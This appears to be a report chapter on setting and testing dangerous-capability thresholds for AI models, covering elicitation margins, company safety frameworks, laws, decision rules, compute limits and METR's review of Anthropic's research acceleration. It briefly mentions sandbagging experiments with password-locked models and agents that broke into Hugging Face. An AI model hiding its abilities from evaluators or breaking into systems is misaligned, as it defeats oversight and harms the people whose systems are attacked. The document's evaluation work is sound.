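Since elicitation is never complete, a developer can add a safety margin to the measured score. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their margin covers any gains further work might bring. Afterwards, another team tries to beat the score, and the evaluators compare their projection with what the model later achieves.

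Records of such attempts provide a starting point. Suppose a model scores 30% on the final tasks, with a 95% interval that reaches 35%. In three earlier projects, a second team beat the first team's score by 3, 5 and 12 points. A cautious institute could add the largest of these gains to the top of the interval and plan for a model that can reach 47%. It shouldn't count any inflation from picking the best harness as part of the margin, because that inflation depends on noise in the test and is unrelated to what attackers might discover.

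The 12-point margin is based on past improvements, and the next improvement may be larger. OpenAI's two changes to the ARC-AGI-3 harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, about twice this margin. More experiments would give the institute a longer record, but they can test only methods people have already thought of. Sandbagging experiments don't remove this limit, because researchers know the full ability of their test models only through the password, and a real model has no password that reveals its maximum.

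The right size for the margin also depends on how long it has to last and how much harm a mistake would do. A developer that can retest a model every three months and withdraw it needs to cover only the improvements that might appear before the next test. A developer that publishes the weights can't recall them, so its margin has to cover every method anyone invents later. The developer or regulator has to decide how much risk of underestimating the model is acceptable, since measuring the model can't determine that.

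## Defining a threshold for a dangerous capability

After estimating a model's best performance, a safety institute needs a threshold to compare it with. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator acts, for example by requiring stronger safeguards. Companies usually define their thresholds in words, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. No test measures that directly, so someone has to turn the words into tasks and a cut-off score.

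### From a harm to a number

Developers start with threat modelling, which means working out with experts how a harm could come about. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading AI companies, they choose broad areas of risk, write detailed threat scenarios based on past events and expected model abilities, and then design tests around those scenarios. This invented example follows one scenario through to a number:

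1. The threat scenario is a gang that breaks into hospital networks and locks the computers until the hospital pays.
2. The actors are three people who can program but have never attacked a network. They target 50 hospitals a year and have \$15,000 for computing, or \$300 per hospital.
3. Experts say that such gangs can already trick an employee into revealing a password. They usually fail to get from that employee's computer to the server with the patient records, and succeed at only one hospital in 50. The ability to make that move would remove the obstacle.
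4. Testers can't attack real hospitals, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, scorable stand-ins for the harmful activity. They build 75 simulated hospital networks with typical outdated software and mistakes. The agent starts on an employee's computer and succeeds if it takes control of the records server.
5. The regulator decides that ten successful attacks a year by such a gang would be unacceptable. Ten out of 50 gives a cut-off of 20%.
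6. If a model reaches the cut-off, the developer can't release it until a red team has failed to get around its safeguards.

The 20% threshold depends heavily on the earlier steps. If five such gangs were active, they would attack 250 hospitals, and a success rate of only 4% would produce ten successful attacks. The calculation also assumes that the simulated networks are as hard to attack as real ones, which testers have to check separately. The regulator has to decide that ten attacks are too many, because no measurement can establish that cutoff.

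### Turning the words into an estimand

A company might have written this threshold as "the model can significantly help inexperienced people attack important computer networks". Two testers could read that sentence differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The scenario supplies a definite meaning for each part:

| Words | Meaning in the test |
|---|---|
| "Inexperienced people" | Any harness that three ordinary programmers could build in a month, including from free tools |
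| "Important computer networks" | Hospital networks like the 75 simulated ones |
| "Can" | At least one success in three fresh runs, at up to \$100 each |
| "Significantly" | Success on at least 20% of networks, compared with 2% without the model |

If $C$ is that class of harnesses, $P$ the population of hospital networks and $b$ a budget of \$100 per run, the estimand is

$$\theta = \max_{h \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\left[\,1-(1-p(t,m,h,b))^3\,\right]$$

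This assumes that the three runs are independent. The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model had a 7% chance of success per run on every network, it would break into 19.6% of them within three runs. A tester who reported only the 7% would make a model close to the threshold look well below it.

### What the companies' thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyber attacks. The table compares its four thresholds with some of those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

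| Threshold | What a test could check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Results for people with, for example, "undergraduate STEM degrees" | How much help is "significantly" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Results for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, compared with using 2023's best AI models | Whether the model can "functionally substitute" for one of a few hundred top specialists |
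| Anthropic, sabotage | How well a model can act without anyone noticing | Whether sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier is "plausible" |
| Anthropic, AI research | Whether progress has doubled, or whether models can replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost | Whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling |
| OpenAI, known weapons | Results for novices, compared with using the tools of 2021 | How much help is meaningful |
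| OpenAI, AI research | Researchers' output with and without the model | Whether the effect matches giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Results for people with low to medium resources | Whether the help would add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Cost compared with human researchers | Whether the model could do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI |

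Most entries in the middle column describe the people or the comparison, and none of these thresholds includes a cut-off score on a named test. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on the company's test of whether models can stand in for its researchers, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Without a cut-off, a reader can't tell how close that improvement brings the model to the threshold.

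A threshold can be ambiguous even when it contains a number. In February 2026 Anthropic described its research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast.

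Companies also differ in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks list the safeguards the developer must add, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit unconditionally to following the recommendations.

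### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more measurement than the companies' own frameworks do. Developers who sign it choose their own cut-offs, but they must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by what models can do. They must also add a safety margin for errors such as incomplete elicitation, and their testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario.

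California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than \$1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify the scores, harnesses or budgets to use when testing for that risk. Large developers have to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. According to GovAI, company frameworks provided a foundation for both state laws and the EU's rules, so it isn't surprising that the laws omit the same numbers as the frameworks.

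A developer can also write a legal compliance framework that differs from its voluntary policy. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for this, saying its compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

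A rule-out test measures something an attacker would need the model to do. If an agent can't find its way from one computer to another on a simple practice network, it can't help a gang attack a hospital's network. If it can make that move, it may still face other obstacles. A rule-in test comes close enough to the real activity that success is strong evidence of danger. Failure is weaker evidence of safety, since the model might have succeeded with a better harness.

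The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in what they can establish:

| Assessment | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | The new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe | Ruling out danger cheaply |
| Bottleneck | Testers check whether the model can guide novices through laboratory work that currently stops them | Ruling out danger if the obstacle remains |
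| Threat simulation | Novices attempt a safe version of a long sequence of steps, with and without the model | Ruling danger in, or measuring how large it is |

A developer can start with the cheapest assessment and move down the table only if the result isn't reassuring. Relative assessments don't work for the most capable model in the world, because no stronger model has already been judged safe. A bottleneck assessment can give false reassurance if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. For example, the gang might pay a criminal \$200 for access to the records server and not need the model for that step.

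Rule-in evidence, which shows that a model has a capability, can be convincing after very few runs. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, finishing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. A single success in ten proves that the model can complete the task but leaves its success rate uncertain, since the result is compatible with a probability as low as 0.5% or as high as 39%.

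A model is in a grey zone when it passes the rule-out tests but no rule-in test has settled whether it has the dangerous capability. Anthropic faced this problem in biology. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's view that the available tests could neither exclude a high risk nor demonstrate one. In the same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

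### Deciding with an uncertain score

Return to the hospital networks, and suppose the testers estimate a success rate of 14% with a standard error of 4 points, which is about what 75 networks would give. To rule the capability out, they need an upper limit on the true rate. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

$$14 + 1.645 \times 4 = 20.6\%$$

The decision depends on whether the developer compares the 20% cut-off with the estimate, which is well below it, or with the upper bound, which is just above it. The developer might also add a margin of, say, 5 points because attackers may get the model to perform better than the testers did.

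The last two columns of this table show how often each rule would be wrong if attackers scored 5 points higher than the testers and the standard error were always 4. Attackers succeed 20% of the time with the dangerous model and 15% of the time with the acceptable model.

| Rule | Figure compared with 20% | Decision | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm on the acceptable one |
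|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 14% | Release | 89% | Under 1% |
| Upper bound | 20.6% | Add safeguards | 35% | 20% |
| Upper bound plus margin | 25.6% | Add safeguards | 5% | 65% |

Deciding on the estimate alone almost never holds back an acceptable model, but it misses nearly nine in ten dangerous ones. The most cautious rule catches 95% of the dangerous models but also holds back 65% of the acceptable ones. Testing on 300 networks halves the standard error to 2 points. The most cautious rule then holds back only 20% of acceptable models and still catches 95% of dangerous ones.

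The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, $M$ the cost of missing the danger and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

$$qM > (1-q)F \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the testers had no earlier evidence about the success rate and ignored the elicitation gap, an estimate of 14% would leave about a 7% chance that the true rate was above 20%. Safeguards would then be worthwhile if a missed danger cost more than 14 times as much as a false alarm. If an unnecessary delay would cost the developer \$20 million in sales and a missed danger would cost hospitals and patients \$1 billion, the developer should add safeguards whenever $q$, the chance that the true rate is above 20%, is more than 2%. Using a 95% bound sets that cutoff at 5%, which is right only if a missed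 danger costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. The developer bears most of the cost of a delay and little of the cost of an attack, which is a reason not to let it choose the rule alone.

The rule should also state whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the upper bound is below 20%, a small and noisy test counts against release, so the developer has a reason to test more. If the regulator must show that the lower bound is above 20%, the same noise makes this harder to show, which favors the developer. Here the lower bound is 7.4%, so the regulator would not meet that burden.

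Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling in the speed of the company's progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that this speed had roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Plausible values therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and the policy doesn't specify a level of confidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic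 had activated part of its policy.

### How a developer can move the result

A developer who is free to choose the test conditions can often choose the answer without falsifying anything. Here are three invented results for the same model on the same 75 networks:

| Setup | Estimate | Upper bound | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at up to \$5, minimal harness | 6% | 10.5% | Below |
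| Three runs at up to \$100, harness built from free tools | 14% | 20.6% | Just above |
| Ten runs at up to \$100, same harness | 26% | 34.3% | Far above |

All three scores could be accurate, but the \$5 test is the wrong one for a gang that can spend \$300 per hospital, and the ten-run test is for a gang that can spend more than three times that. A press release with only the line "the model scored 6%, well below our 20% threshold" would be true but badly misleading.

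This can happen without the developer intending it. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Outsiders can't always check a developer's assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research relied substantially on evidence that isn't public.

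The threshold should specify the harness class, the budget, the number of attempts and the decision rule before anyone tests the model. As computing gets cheaper, the regulator should update these specifications on a schedule, and the developer should retest important older models after each update, as Epoch AI did after upgrading its harness.

### Training compute as a substitute

Governments have often avoided these difficulties by regulating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation for the main stage of training is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts,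 and the choice of harness doesn't affect it. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk.

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, largely because training methods are improving. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match this year's $10^{26}$-operation model with about $10^{25}$ operations in two years.

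A training compute limit of $10^{26}$ FLOPs may still catch the most powerful models. Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more. Still, a regulator needs to catch more than the most powerful models. McCandlish says that because regulation relied on this limit, it didn't cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of $10^{25}$ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

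Pretraining loss, another quantity from training, has similar problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common limit on it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with these figures, which appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

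| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable without changing that loss.

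These objections are strong against using compute to decide whether a model is dangerous, but much weaker against using it to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 for a two-stage system in which developers would test every model above a compute limit, and regulators would restrict only the models that the tests found dangerous. Without the compute limit, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are almost certainly not dangerous.

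The filter's limit should be low because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a missed model is not tested at all. This supports $10^{25}$ over $10^{26}$, and the regulator has to keep lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient. Transformer also mentions adding other criteria, such as training cost or a capability similar to that of models above the limit. The capability criterion would catch an unusually efficient model, but applying it would require running at least a cheap benchmark.

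### Triggers in the 2026 pacing proposals

Most evaluation rules apply when a developer releases a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would apply earlier. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the essay appeared on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the events that would lead to an assessment or a delay:

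| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally | It assesses alignment, monitoring and security |
| Government agencies or licensed testers find an unacceptable risk in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control or national security | Regulators can block release, training or internal use |
| A model is much more capable than its predecessors | The company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work; an agency can extend the wait |
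| A model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety | Regulators can block its training or deployment |

Anthropic has begun its own, smaller version of the wait. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities until 14 days after training, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

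Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but proposes no values and would leave them to a qualified agency. That agency would have to define "much more capable" as carefully as the gang's success rate. Suppose it chose a gain of 5 points on a capability index, and a new model gained 4 points with a standard error of 1.5. The upper bound on the gain would be 6.5 points, so the company would have to wait if the rule used the upper bound, but not if it used the estimate. At the start of training there is no model to test, so the agency would need forecasts from earlier models and planned compute, followed by tests during training.

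Some critics think the plan gives regulators too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator a single point of failure and argues that the largest companies would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Publishing the estimand and the decision rule would reduce that danger because outsiders could challenge a decision on its evidence. Large companies could still lobby over the threshold.

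Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz supports mandatory assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz adds that required tests achieve little unless a bad result has consequences.

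The outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof, as an earlier draft bill from Anthropic shows. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The government would then have to make the case for blocking the model, and with evidence like the hospital results it would probably lose.

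## Checking that a threshold test tracks the danger

The hospital threshold assumes that a model able to break into 20% of the simulated networks could also break into 20% of real ones. The regulator will hold back models that pose little danger if real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones, and will release models that need stronger safeguards if real networks are easier to attack.

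Exam designers define validity as how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Extra runs don't improve validity, because they can't show whether real hospitals use the same software as the simulated ones.

### What to check

A valid test covers the steps that decide whether the harm happens. The gang in the example has to reach the records server and destroy the hospital's backups, or the hospital will restore its files and refuse to pay. If models are much worse at destroying backups than at reaching the server, a test that ends at the server overstates the danger.

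The scores should also separate people who clearly differ in skill. If penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, break into 70% of the simulated networks and first-year computing students break into 5%, the test seems to measure the right skill. If the students break into 60%, the networks are too easy, and a model's score of 20% is weak evidence that it could attack a hospital.

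Scores should predict what happens outside the test too, and the cut-off should fall where the risk becomes unacceptable. Some hospitals might let testers attack their networks under supervision. Here are invented results for four models:

| Model | Simulated networks | Real networks, with permission |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| B | 20% | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| C | 40% | 8 of 40 (20%) |
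| D | 60% | 14 of 40 (35%) |

The regulator wanted to act once a model could break into 20% of real networks. Model C reaches that level with a simulated score of 40%, so the cut-off for simulated scores should be about 40%. The original cut-off of 20% would have held back model B, which nearly always failed on real networks. But model C's 20% comes from 8 successes in 40, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 35%, so a cautious regulator would choose a somewhat lower cut-off.

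### Human baselines and planted abilities

Testers need results from both experts and novices. Experts show that the tasks are possible, and novices show whether the tasks require skill that real attackers lack. Both groups should have the time and tools they would have in real life.

METR estimates the length of a task from the time people take on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account makes models' time horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error in these baseline times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so poor baselines distort a threshold for absolute ability more than one for the rate of improvement.

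Chemists check a test for lead by running it on water with a known amount of lead added. Evaluators can build a similar positive control by training a copy of a model until it can break into about half of a separate set of simulated networks. A team that doesn't know which copy it has then runs the threshold test. If the team reports 15%, its harness, budget or grader is making the test understate the model's ability. An old, weak model can serve as a negative control, since a high score from it would point to a loophole.

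The sandbagging contest described earlier was a check of this kind. Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of five correctly. Positive controls are limited because a planted ability may be easier to bring out than one a model learned by itself. In biology, planting the ability could also mean creating the dangerous model.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants the model and the others only ordinary tools, then compare how often each group succeeds. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

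*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

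The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the whole workflow. The same calculation used for comparing two models gives it an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to at least about 22%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models. This trial couldn't show whether better answers would lead to success in a laboratory.

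The contrast suggests that computer-based biology tests can greatly exaggerate how much a model helps with physical work, though the two trials had different participants and tasks. Both papers appeared in February 2026, so neither covers this year's stronger models. Volunteers may also be less determined than someone planning an attack.

Trials can also reveal when people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date, and the trial measured only time. But the programmers' misjudgment is a reason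 to be cautious about surveys, which companies have started using to judge whether their models can automate research.

### When every new model passes

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning models already got close to the maximum score.

A rule-out test is useful only while harmless models fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones can solve the test. A model that fails has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, and one that solves it has a 35% chance. Once nearly every model solves the test, dangerous or not, a success leaves the chance at about 10%.

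Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this evidence. The lowest option on the form was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a higher answer to clarify, but following up only on worrying answers can bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question.

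METR also objected to the question itself, because AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation. For example, AI could do all the engineering and run every experiment while people still chose the research direction. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%, along with other measures, such as how fast algorithms become more efficient.

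METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use is a good check on a threshold, but it comes too late to inform the release decision. It also depends on people noticing and reporting the harm. If a model caused ten successful attacks a year on average and victims reported one in five, there would be a 14% chance of a year with no reports.

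The speed-ups reported in surveys have since grown. The LessWrong user wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x, and all the company's tests of AI research were close to saturation. For Claude Mythos, the reported speed-up was 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. By October, staff were reporting a speed-up of about 12x with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

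Counting output has a similar weakness, because the same increase in output can fit very different speedups. METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied about its researchers. The increase could mean that AI made coding at least 23 times faster and the extra code was worth little, or that AI sped up coding much less and the extra code was worth a lot.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

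Anthropic's current research threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, so checking it means studying the company as well as its models. The most thorough outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, internal surveys, and records of improvements in training methods.

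METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the earlier figure from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares growth before and after October 2025. It depends on the choices in the analysis:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
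|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Toby Ord's adjustment for a larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The measured speed-up depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it found that growth was 1.9 times as fast after the change as before if the change was set at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it was set at Opus 4.6. Very few models come after the change in the second comparison, so one strong model can raise the ratio a lot.

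The philosopher Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the index isn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. The index is the main part of METR's evidence that the public can see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

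METR also had to work out whether AI was causing the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews and surveys were consistent with this explanation. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude was completing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision. But METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

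Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's report, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could help other companies move faster. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing those details.

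### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met both. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

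Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work. Because computing also contributes to progress, algorithmic improvement would have to speed up by more than overall progress, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 3. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly 10 times. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement depends on the assumed formula. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5.

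The choice of baseline is debatable. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Under the policy, the comparison should be with the fastest sustained rate, and a faster baseline would lower the ratio.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had not yet sped up the company's progress by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

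*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's progress. But Anthropic relied on a forecast to decide that it had met the threshold, so a test with a fixed cut-off score would not have settled the question.

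### Do proxy tasks overstate or understate the danger?

Many critics say that proxy tasks overstate danger because they are too tidy. A simulated network may have no security staff watching it, and a programming test has a clear goal and an automatic grader. Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show much shorter time horizons on real research work than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. The difference between the two biology trials also supports this criticism, as does METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

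Other evidence suggests that proxies understate danger. In March, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check, given a good harness and a budget similar to the cost of human labour. METR's estimate at the time was about 12 hours, on a different set of tasks. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, even as AI solves famous open problems. Agents have also broken into a real company, Hugging Face.

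The two kinds of error can affect the same score. Suppose a model breaks into 20% of simulated networks, but attackers with a better harness could break into 30%. If security staff on real networks would stop two-thirds of those otherwise successful attacks, the real success rate would be 10%. Correcting only for the harness would give 30%, and correcting only for the defenders would give about 7%.

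Testers can measure each effect separately by running the same agent on the same networks with and without defenders, and by asking a second team to try to build a better harness than the first team's. For AI research, the closest equivalent is to give randomly chosen projects access to a new model, hold computing budgets fixed and compare their progress with that of projects without access. Such a trial would miss gains from reorganising the whole company around AI, and researchers who are used to working with AI may refuse to go without it.
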